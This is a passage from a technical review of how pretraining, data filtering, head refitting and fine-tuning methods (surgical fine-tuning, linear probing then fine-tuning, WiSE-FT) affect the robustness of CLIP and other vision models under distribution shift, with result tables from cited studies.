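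They also cleaned the test sets, since ImageNet-R and several others contained pictures from the wrong domain. They then trained CLIP models of the same design on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy over five natural and seven rendition test sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
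| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on natural images. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on a random sample.

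Besides renditions, the strict filter removed about 64% of LAION as ambiguous, including collages and photographs with drawn elements. Their removal might also have lowered accuracy, but the model in the last row also trained without them and did slightly better on renditions than the model trained on the random sample. Adding renditions was therefore enough to recover the lost accuracy.

The filter was also imperfect. On separate LAION images, 95% of those it classified as natural were labelled natural, so up to 3 million of the 57 million may be something else. Most of these could be ambiguous, but any renditions among them would have helped the natural-only model, so its accuracy with no renditions may be lower than 17.8%.

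On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the natural-only models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so CLIP's advantage on these test sets doesn't depend on drawings in the training data. This result is more favourable to general features, but the advantage could still come from coverage, because the web also contains many photographs of objects from odd angles, which the researchers did not filter out.

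### Why the two experiments give different answers

Pruning by similarity removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their domain classifiers to the earlier data, they found that renditions made up at least 7.9% of the LAION images before pruning (about 15.8 million) and at least 6.4% after it (about 12.0 million).

If a test set contains a sketch of a dog, pruning removes very similar sketches from the training data but keeps sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP could then recognise the sketched dog by combining what it learned about sketches from the cats and chairs with what it learned about dogs from photographs. Filtering by domain removes the sketches of cats and chairs as well. The experiments are therefore compatible. CLIP needs few close matches to the test images, but it does much better if it has seen other pictures in the same style.

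Whether this counts as generalisation depends on how well a model can combine a familiar style with a class it knows only from photographs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this by controlling which classes CLIP saw in each domain during training. Training on other classes from the test domain brought CLIP's performance much closer to that of a model that had seen the tested classes there, but a gap remained. Performance got worse when training included only some of the tested classes in that domain. A likely reason is that if all the training sketches show cats, the model learns sketch style as a spurious cue for "cat", which misleads it on a sketch of a dog.

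CLIP learns something about drawings from photographs, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing on test sets with so many classes. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to natural training sets of different sizes, the sets with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But a small number of renditions still helped more than a much larger number of photographs.

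These experiments tested whole zero-shot classifiers, so they don't show whether removing renditions damaged the features or the head. In the natural-only model, the text encoder that supplies the head's weights had learned only from captions of natural images. The image features might separate sketched dogs from sketched cats even if the head's weights fit only photographs. That would also explain why a few renditions are enough when there are many photographs, although the backbone might instead learn the missing features quickly.

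### DomainBed images that pretraining already handled well

The same dispute affects newer results on DomainBed, where many methods now fine-tune CLIP. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked which test images these methods get right. For each image x with correct class y, they computed an alignment score before any fine-tuning,

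alignment(x, y) = cos(φ(x), t_y),

where φ(x) is CLIP's feature vector for the image and t_y is the text encoder's output for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning well. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted it only weakly.

They discarded images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text. They called the remaining images aligned if the score was above 0.21 and misaligned if it was lower. They chose the 0.21 cutoff by eye, at the point where accuracy began to rise sharply.

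The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with CLIPood, a method that keeps the fine-tuned network close to the original CLIP. The last row is an "oracle" that was also trained on labelled images from the test domain. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, exclude the wildlife-camera dataset TerraIncognita because results on it differ greatly from those on the other four.

| Training | Aligned, five datasets | Misaligned, five datasets | Aligned, without TerraIncognita | Misaligned, without TerraIncognita |
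|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% | 78.4% | 54.6% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 90.0% | 66.4% |
| Oracle | 91.0% | 75.8% | 90.4% | 74.0% |

Across all five datasets, CLIPood is 6 points below the oracle on aligned images and 19 points below on misaligned ones. TerraIncognita accounts for much of both gaps. Without it, CLIPood nearly matches the oracle on aligned images and trails by about 8 points on misaligned ones. On TerraIncognita, CLIPood trails by 30 points on aligned images and 63 on misaligned ones, so good alignment was not enough to match the oracle there.

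Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what was learned in pretraining and add few general features. The split supports the first claim better than the second. An image's alignment is the score that CLIP's zero-shot head assigns to the correct class, so a low score could come from poor features or a poor head. The oracle retrains the network, so its success doesn't show which is the cause either.

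An image can have low alignment even if pretraining covered similar pictures. Teterwak and colleagues found that objects in misaligned images tended to be smaller, except on TerraIncognita. CLIP's training data may include many photographs of whole streets, but such a photograph labelled "car" may still match the phrase "a photo of a car" poorly. Misaligned images are also harder to classify for an oracle, a network trained on their own domain. On DomainNet, which includes clip art and quick drawings, the oracle's accuracy falls from 81.6% on aligned images to 48.8% on misaligned ones.

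### Distortions designed to be new

Researchers can also test models on images that the web is unlikely to contain. Blur, noise and compression, the distortions in ImageNet-C, are common online, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses six stranger ones. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another redraws it as bent vertical lines, and a third shifts parts of the picture and its colour channels sideways. The other three cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other photographs ("stickers"), or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

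To check that its distortions were new, the LAION-C paper compared the mean and covariance of CLIP features between datasets. The resulting distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. So LAION-C is further from ordinary web images than ImageNet-C is, but this doesn't prove that LAION contains nothing like it.

The team tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose chatbots and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table shows some of the results.

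| Classifier | All distortions | Geometric shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a very large vision transformer | 67.5% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| ViT-H, pretrained as a CLIP model on LAION | 57.3% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| BEiT-v2-L | 47.7% | 11.8% | 43.8% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 34.3% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 21.2% | 7.0% |

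The best models beat a ResNet-50 by more than 40 points on pictures that are probably new to all of them, which training-data coverage can't easily explain. This is some of the better evidence for general features, but the models also differ in size, architecture and training method. EVA, for example, was trained partly to fill in hidden parts of images, which might prepare it for partly covered objects even if its training images contained no stickers. That can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2 was trained in a similar way and scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

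High scores on LAION-C can also come from the wrong features. At the strongest setting, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify the picture from what remains of the background. Such a model would do well on LAION-C but badly on Waterbirds.

Fine-tuning the ViT-H on distorted ImageNet pictures raised its average from about 57% to 88%, so most of the pictures still contained enough information to classify them. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its score doesn't show how current systems would perform. LAION-C has been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on its distortions. Anyone using it to test generalisation would first need to check that the model hasn't trained on them.

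### Experiments that could settle the question

A direct test would train two backbones on equal numbers of images, one with a domain included and one with it excluded, and then fit new heads on both. The 2024 filtering study already provides much of the first step. If a head fitted on labelled sketches worked equally well on both backbones, photographs would be enough to learn the features, and the earlier loss would have come from the head. If the backbone trained without renditions did much worse even with a new head, the problem would be its features. Fitting the same kind of head on an ImageNet backbone would show whether pretraining on web photographs gives better features for sketches than pretraining on ImageNet.

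The exclusion would need an audit, because even a few missed renditions might matter. If auditors inspect n random images from the filtered set and find no renditions, they can be 95% confident that renditions make up less than about 3/n of the set. With 57 million images, finding none in a sample of 3,000 would still allow up to about 57,000 renditions. Lowering that limit to 1,000 would require checking about 171,000 images. Researchers could also add known numbers of renditions back, starting at a thousand, to find how many it takes to raise accuracy.

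Because training new backbones takes a lot of compute, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* proposes instead removing the contaminating knowledge from a trained CLIP model and testing how well it then generalises. It is hard to know whether the knowledge is gone. After this treatment, a model may fail on sketches because its outputs have changed, while its features still separate the classes. Fitting a new head on labelled sketches would help to detect this, but if the head did well, the features could be either remnants of the knowledge that was meant to be removed or general features learned from photographs. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a backbone that never trained on sketches.

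Renditions are also a fairly easy domain to exclude, because people can usually recognise a drawing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect similar results for other domains but think some will be hard to define well enough to filter. ImageNet-A is an example, because its photographs have little in common except that a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

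## Which shifts better features repair and which they leave

CLIP did badly on drawings when its training data contained almost none. Every combination of bird and background in the Waterbirds test set also appears in training, but networks still fail there because they learned to rely on the background. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pretraining can help a network handle unfamiliar inputs but can't correct a bias in the data used for fine-tuning.

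One study compared 55 pretrained networks fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 networks trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, none had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion weights and had learned from two billion captioned images.

### Extrapolation and bias

A shift requires *extrapolation* if the new data include inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution. A network that learned to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs has to extrapolate to classify photographs taken at night. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this an *out-of-support* shift.

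In an *in-support* shift, every new input could have appeared in training, and only the proportions differ. If 90% of the cats in training are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a test set with the reverse pattern contains no new kind of picture, but a network that relies on the setting will misclassify many of the images. Spurious correlations and label shift are usually in-support, while the shifts in DomainBed nearly always require extrapolation.

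The training distribution here means the distribution of the fine-tuning data. If that data has no night photographs, a night photograph counts as extrapolation, even if the pretraining data contained many. The rule holds whether pretraining helps by teaching general features or by covering the test domain.

### Why the starting weights matter only for new inputs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues motivate the rule with logistic regression, where pretraining changes only the starting weights. Training minimises

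L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x)),

where y is +1 or −1. They assume that this loss has a minimum and that the training inputs all lie in a subspace W, which means that some directions of the input space never vary in training.

Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w. These inputs all lie in W, so the part of w at right angles to W never changes. The loss depends only on the part of w inside W, where it has a single lowest point w*. With a suitable step size, gradient descent therefore reaches w* inside W from any start, and the final weights are

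ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to W).

The second term has no effect on an input inside W, so the prediction there is the same with or without pretraining. On other inputs, the starting weights can change the prediction.

In the earlier two-cue example, training ends with a weight of 2.2 on the bird and 2.9 on the background, even if pretraining set them to 10 and 0. Suppose the classifier also has a third input, which describes the bird's outline against a night sky. Because this input is zero in every daytime training picture, training leaves its weight where pretraining set it. A good starting weight would help at night, but the classifier would still follow the background by day.

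The argument only partly applies to neural networks. Pretraining also changes their features, so the head receives different inputs. And if some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, the loss has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it further. Large networks often fit every training example, as the ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds.

### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on real networks by altering ImageNet to create four shifts. A tint replaces a quarter of each pixel's value with a colour.

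| Shift | Training images | Test images | Requires extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have their class's tint, half a random one | All have a random tint | No |
| Label shift | 500 of the classes supply 20% of the images | The same 500 classes supply 80% | No |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Yes |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Yes |

They fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained vision transformer, AugReg. Both had almost no effective robustness on the first two shifts and a substantial amount on the last two. To save compute, they fitted the baseline to a single network at different stages of training, which makes the baseline less reliable than one fitted to many networks.

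The result for the spurious tint held at most strengths of the bias. But when 90% of the training images had their class's tint, the pretrained networks showed some effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with other tints were then so rare that the shift came close to requiring extrapolation. CLIP also stayed robust to the spurious tint when they fine-tuned it only slightly from its zero-shot head, but its accuracy was then lower on both the original and the shifted images. The rule therefore applies to networks fine-tuned until they do well on the biased data.

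Natural shifts mix familiar and unfamiliar images. To separate them, the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted test set. They counted a picture as requiring extrapolation if the classifier estimated that it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet's distribution as under the shifted one, and as in-support otherwise. Only 162 of 50,889 sketches, 588 of 30,000 renditions and 1,920 of 10,000 ImageNet-V2 photographs were in-support.

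On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, effective robustness was much higher for pictures that required extrapolation than for familiar ones. The pictures that required extrapolation were also harder, which left more room for improvement, but a large difference remained after the researchers matched the two groups for difficulty. The estimate for familiar sketches is rough because there were few of them.

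On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was low in both sets. The classifier placed 81% of these photographs in the extrapolation set, although they look much like the rest. For pretraining to help, a difference from the training data must therefore be not only detectable but also a cause of the errors.

The benefit of pretraining for extrapolation also varies. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that effective robustness after fine-tuning depended mainly on the amount of pretraining data and little on the diversity of the images. For CLIP, Fang and colleagues had concluded that the choice of images mattered most. Pretraining can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Salman and colleagues that a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, remained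 highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

### Pretraining combined with less biased data

If pretraining and bias correction fix different errors, using both should fix more than either does alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW satellite images, where a classifier has to work on images from later years and also do well in regions with little training data. They compared ResNet-50s trained from scratch with a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50, and refitted the heads of both with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). Pretraining and DFR each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. On FMoW, though, DFR also adapts the head to later years,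 as in the earlier experiments.

An engineer can also avoid the bias by fine-tuning on different data. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 pictures of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, leaving everything outside the hair unchanged. In these 64 pictures, nothing except hair colour predicts the label.

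A CLIP model fine-tuned on the 64 pictures was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and its overall accuracy was still high. Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures were robust too, but much less accurate, even with many more pictures. CLIP was also better at applying what it learned from women to men, the kind of extrapolation the rule predicts.

Fine-tuning on 64 unedited pictures of women, half of them blond, also gave a robust and accurate model, though the edited pictures worked better. The method needed more than 64 labelled pictures in total, because the researchers also used labelled data to choose the training settings. CLIP's starting head came from the phrases "blond" and "non-blond", so the model could already classify hair colour to some extent before fine-tuning. Comparing the fine-tuned model with that zero-shot classifier would show how much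 the 64 pictures added.

### Why a better backbone helped on Waterbirds

The earlier comparison of backbones on Waterbirds seems to contradict the rule. With ordinary heads trained on the same biased images, ConvNext Large scored 20 points higher than a ResNet-50 on the worst group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted only accuracy above a line, while Izmailov and colleagues compared raw worst-group accuracy, but this difference doesn't fully explain the conflict. Mean accuracy hardly predicted worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ordinary heads, so we wouldn't expect a generally better network to gain 20 points.

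A more likely explanation is that ConvNext Large provides a more reliable bird feature. The logistic-regression argument keeps the inputs fixed, but a new backbone changes them. In the two-cue example, the head switched to the bird cue once it was right more often in training than the background cue, which was right 95% of the time. With refitted heads, the ResNet-50 scored 91.1% on the worst group and ConvNext Large scored 97.2%, so the two fall on either side of that threshold. This explanation predicts that pattern, but the match may be a coincidence because real features are graded.

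ConvNext Large's bird feature could be so reliable because its pretraining data, ImageNet-22k, includes bird classes. Results on CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour, give some support for this. Networks learn at most a little about hair colour from ImageNet, and the best of 78 networks with ordinary heads scored only 7 points higher than the ResNet-50 on the worst group.

ConvNext Large might also learn more from the few exceptions in the training data, such as the 5% of waterbirds that are on land. The pretrained networks seemed to do this when 90% of images had their class's tint. But exceptions are about as rare in CelebA, where about 6% of the blond people are men, and better backbones helped much less there.

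Researchers could test whether ConvNext Large's advantage on Waterbirds comes from the bird classes in ImageNet-22k by pretraining it once without them and once on an equally large subset that includes them. If it does, most of the advantage should disappear without those classes. To test the role of exceptions, they could paste together ten times as many training images in the same proportions, which would give the ResNet-50 560 waterbirds on land. It should then catch up if a shortage of exceptions was the problem, but stay behind if its bird feature is less reliable than the background.

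Both tests should also include a head fitted on balanced images, to separate feature error from head error. *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?* uses heads fitted on shifted data for the same reason.

### Which layers to adapt

An engineer with a small labelled sample of the new data can also choose which part of the network to retrain. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large source dataset, then froze all but one block of layers and retrained that block on a small target dataset. They tried every block and compared the best one with retraining the whole network.

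In the table, CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C contain corrupted images. Living-17 and Entity-30 keep the same classes but change the subgroups within them, such as the kinds of vegetable in the "vegetables" class. CIFAR-Flip keeps the CIFAR-10 images but changes each label y (0 to 9) to 9 − y.

| Target data | No retraining | Whole network | Best single block | Position of best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
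| CIFAR-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0.0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

Lee and colleagues describe these as average accuracies, but the Waterbirds and CelebA scores without retraining are so far below 50% that they are probably worst-group accuracies.

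The best block to retrain is near the part of the computation that the shift affects. Noise changes the pixels, so the early layers need to change and the later layers can stay fixed. On Waterbirds, the features are already good, but the head has to weight them differently. Some of the gains from retraining one block instead of the whole network are small, and on CIFAR-C the gap shrank as the target sample grew, so there is less reason to freeze layers when target data is plentiful.

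A two-layer network shows why the layer to change depends on the shift. Let the network's output be v·r(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the last, and r sets negative values to zero. If a shift replaces every input x with Ax, and A is invertible, changing B to BA⁻¹ undoes the shift exactly. Changing v may not help. For example, if all the hidden values were positive and A reverses the sign of every input, the hidden values all become zero, and no choice of v can recover the answer. If the shift instead multiplies every correct output by −1, changing v to −v fixes this. Changing B can't, when all the weights in v are positive, because the output can never be negative.

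Lee and colleagues also proved that retraining both layers can do worse than retraining only the first when target data are scarce. The last layer changes to fit the few new examples and no longer suits inputs they don't cover.

They tested medical and satellite images with a CLIP vision transformer. On Camelyon17's slides from a new hospital, retraining only the first layer raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, while retraining only the last layer raised it to 90.1%. On FMoW, retraining the last three blocks raised accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9%, while retraining only the last layer raised it to 36.9%. So both shifts seem to require changes to the features. But Chen and colleagues' refitted head reached 95.1% on Camelyon17 with a different network, so the last layer may have done worse here because there were too few labels, rather than because the features were poor.

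Later studies fit this pattern. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) took networks that approximate physical simulations and tested them on an unfamiliar family of shapes. Retraining only the head and the normalisation layers, which rescale features, did no better than training a new network from scratch. Adding small trainable modules to the frozen network brought the error to 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 from retraining the whole network, though these figures come from a single draw of the data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* found that the advantage of earlier layers under shift disappeared after fine-tuning the whole network.

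The target sample also has to be suitable. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) argues that retraining only the normalisation layers works well if the sample represents the new domain, even if that domain is far from the original one. The 64 pictures of women did not represent CelebA, but they worked because they removed the bias and CLIP could extrapolate to men.

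An engineer who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can use gradients during training to set how much each layer is updated. Lee and colleagues took larger steps in layers whose gradients were large relative to their weights. In a single run, this matched or beat retraining the whole network on all seven tasks in the table, though it usually did worse than retraining the best single block. The choice of layers matters even more without labels. When they continually adapted a network to a stream of unlabelled ImageNet-C images, updating every layer reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

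### When class frequencies or labels change

A hospital may face several kinds of shift at once. In their review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) note that MRI images vary a lot between scanners and protocols, and that scans with positive findings are rare, which can bias a model towards predicting "normal". Better pretraining may help with a new scanner, but the head needs to change if the model moves from general screening to a specialist clinic where disease is common.

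Under label shift, where only the class frequencies change, the best correction keeps the feature weights unchanged and adds log(P_new(k)/P_old(k)) to the score of each class k. In an invented example, 10% of patients in the training data have flu and 90% have colds, and 80% of flu patients and 20% of cold patients have a fever. Even a patient with a fever has only a 31% chance of flu, so the best classifier based on fever alone always predicts a cold and is wrong 10% of the time.

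In January, 60% of patients have flu, and the same head is wrong 60% of the time. Now 86% of patients with a fever have flu. Adding 2.6 to the flu score relative to the cold score makes the head predict flu for patients with a fever, which cuts its error rate to 20%.

Better features can make this correction unnecessary, but only if they are good enough. If a test were positive in 85% of flu patients and 15% of cold patients, the old head would still always predict a cold and be wrong 60% of the time in January. If the test were positive in 95% of flu patients and 5% of cold patients, the old head would already follow the test and be wrong 5% of the time in both seasons.

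Concept shift changes the correct labels, so better features alone can't help. CIFAR-Flip is an extreme case, in which class 0 swaps labels with class 9, 1 with 8, and so on. The original network scored 0% because it gave the old labels, and a perfect backbone with the old head would score the same. The head only has to swap the weights for each pair of classes. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy to 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for retraining the whole network, which also changed features that were already good.

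A new head is enough only if the features still contain the information the new labels depend on. If a hospital that used to detect tumours starts grading them, a backbone trained only for detection may have discarded the differences between grades, in which case the backbone would need retraining too.

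## How fine-tuning can lose the advantage of good features

Retraining a backbone can give a network features it lacks, but it can also distort good features the network already has. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning the whole network with linear probing. On average, full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate in-distribution and about 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution.

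### The comparison on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. They used a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and, for the other datasets, ResNet-50s pretrained in several ways, including with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. They chose the training settings without using any shifted data. They also tried a combined method, which first fits the head on frozen features and then fine-tunes the whole network from there.

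| Training data | Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a different photo collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat collection | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Living-17 | New subgroups of the same classes | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
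| Entity-30 | New subgroups of the same classes | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| All six datasets | Average in-distribution | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| All six datasets | Average over all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The other four shifts are the ImageNet variants. Linear probing beat fine-tuning by 18 points on each of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and by 6 points on ImageNet-Sketch, but was 2 points behind on ImageNet-V2.

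DomainNet has a large influence on these averages. Without it, the gap under shift falls from 6.9 points to 5.0. Fine-tuning on DomainNet also did worse in-distribution (84.5% against 89.4%), possibly because there were only about 20,000 training images, so its low out-of-distribution score may not be entirely due to the shift.

Linear probing beat fine-tuning only when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. The two test sets where it did worse, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, were built to closely match the original data. To test the effect of feature quality, Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a MoCo-v1 network that was about 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then scored 71% under shift, compared with 66% for linear probing.

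### How the head distorts the features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear model, f(x) = v·Bx, where the matrix B turns an input x into features and v is the head. The correct answer is v\*·B\*x, and pretraining has already brought B close to B\*. When the network trains on an example with correct answer y, gradient descent on the squared error changes the two layers in proportion to

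change in B: (y − v·Bx) v xᵀ,  change in v: (y − v·Bx) Bx.

Every change to B is a multiple of xᵀ, where x is a training input. If an input u is orthogonal to every training input, xᵀu is always zero, so fine-tuning does not change its pretrained features Bu.

An invented example shows why this does harm. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is their sum. Pretraining has found one perfect feature, x₁ + x₂, so the ideal head weight is 1. In the fine-tuning data x₂ is always zero, but in the shifted data x₁ is always zero and x₂ varies. The table shows where fine-tuning ends for three starting values of the head weight.

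| Starting head weight | Final head weight | Final feature | Prediction when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Prediction when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Both answers should be 1. When the head starts at 3, the first prediction for x₁ = 1 is too high by 2. The correction to each layer is the error multiplied by the weight in the other layer, so the feature's weight on x₁ changes three times as fast as the head. Training ends when the product of these two weights is 1, and by then most of the correction has gone into the feature's weight on x₁. The feature's weight on x₂ has not changed, so the head is still far too large for that weight.

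Linear probing can't go wrong in this way. With the feature frozen, the only head that fits the training data has a weight of 1, which also gives the right answer for x₂.

Stopping early doesn't help either. A head that starts at 0 rises towards 0.79 but never passes it, so its prediction for the shifted input is even lower earlier in training than at the end.

For the general model, Kumar and colleagues proved that at every moment of fine-tuning

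√(error under shift) ≥ √σ · [(c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖)/(1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε].

Here ε is the error in the pretrained features and k is their number. The quantity φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²| is large when the starting head v₀ is far from the ideal head v\*. The true weights on the inputs are w\*, and c, between 0 and 1, measures how much the features depend on directions missing from the training data. σ is the smallest mean square of the shifted inputs in any direction. To do well in the missing directions, the head has to move close to v\*. But the two layers change together, so moving the head that far also changes the features of the training inputs and causes errors there.

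As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's error under shift becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. If ε is large, the right-hand side of the bound is negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. Kumar and colleagues also proved that when the features are imperfect, fine-tuning almost always has lower in-distribution error than linear probing, because it can adjust the features to fit the training data.

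Fine-tuning can distort features without destroying the information in them. In the first row of the table, one head worked for both the training and shifted inputs before fine-tuning. Afterwards, a head weight of 1 would still be right for every shifted input, but the training inputs need 0.79. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, fine-tuning has raised the joint error, while the feature error on the shifted data is still zero. This is how fine-tuned networks can do badly in Kumar and colleagues' experiments but well in those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, who fitted the new head partly on images from the test domain.

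### Whether real networks behave like the model

Kumar and colleagues tested two predictions of the theory on deep networks. One was that no stage of fine-tuning matches linear probing on shifted data. Even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, fine-tuning's average accuracy there rose to only 61.3%. Linear probing, tuned on the same data, reached 67.1%, which is consistent with the prediction.

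They also measured how far the features of each Living-17 image moved during fine-tuning. The average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction and much larger than the measurement error, but it is only about 12%. In the linear model, the features of inputs that share nothing with the training data don't move at all. The brown bears in the shifted set have a lot in common with the black bears in the training set, so we should expect their features to move somewhat, but a difference this small is weak support for the idea that fine-tuning makes the two sets of features diverge.

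### Fitting the head first

If a bad starting head causes the damage, a good one should prevent it. In the example, a head that starts at 1 makes no errors on the training data, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Probing before fine-tuning applies this idea, and training the linear head adds little computation. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, probing first raised average accuracy by 0.6 points in-distribution and 9.6 points under shift. On Living-17, the features moved about a twentieth as far as they did in ordinary fine-tuning.

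Kumar and colleagues count the combined method as the best on all ten shifts, but on Entity-30 it scored 0.9 points lower than linear probing, a difference within the margin of error. Their proof that the combined method avoids distortion assumes perfect features, with which linear probing alone would make no errors. Its 2.7-point gain over linear probing under shift is therefore an experimental result that the theory doesn't explain.

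More recently, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that probing first only delays the distortion. In its setting, the new task needs features that pretraining did not supply. The head found by probing compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights, even with unlimited data. Once full fine-tuning begins, the head readjusts and the features change with it. In the paper's experiments, the features ended up about as distorted as after ordinary fine-tuning, and test performance suffered. The remedy it studies is a smaller learning rate for the inner layer than for the head. Kumar and colleagues had tried a higher learning rate for the head on Living-17, where it did worse than probing first. The best remedy may therefore depend on whether the task needs new features.

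### Averaging the weights

CLIP comes with a reasonable zero-shot head, but starting fine-tuning from it isn't enough to protect CLIP's features. When Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet from this head, its average accuracy on five distribution shifts fell from 73.4% to 68.6% (*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, 2021).

Their remedy, called WiSE-FT, takes place after fine-tuning. If θ₀ contains all the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned one, the new classifier is

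f(x, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁),

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than the original. The table gives results for α = 0.5. The last column also includes ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
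| New head only | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Zero-shot averaged with new head | 83.7% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 79.7% | 75.9% |
| Zero-shot averaged with full fine-tuning | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

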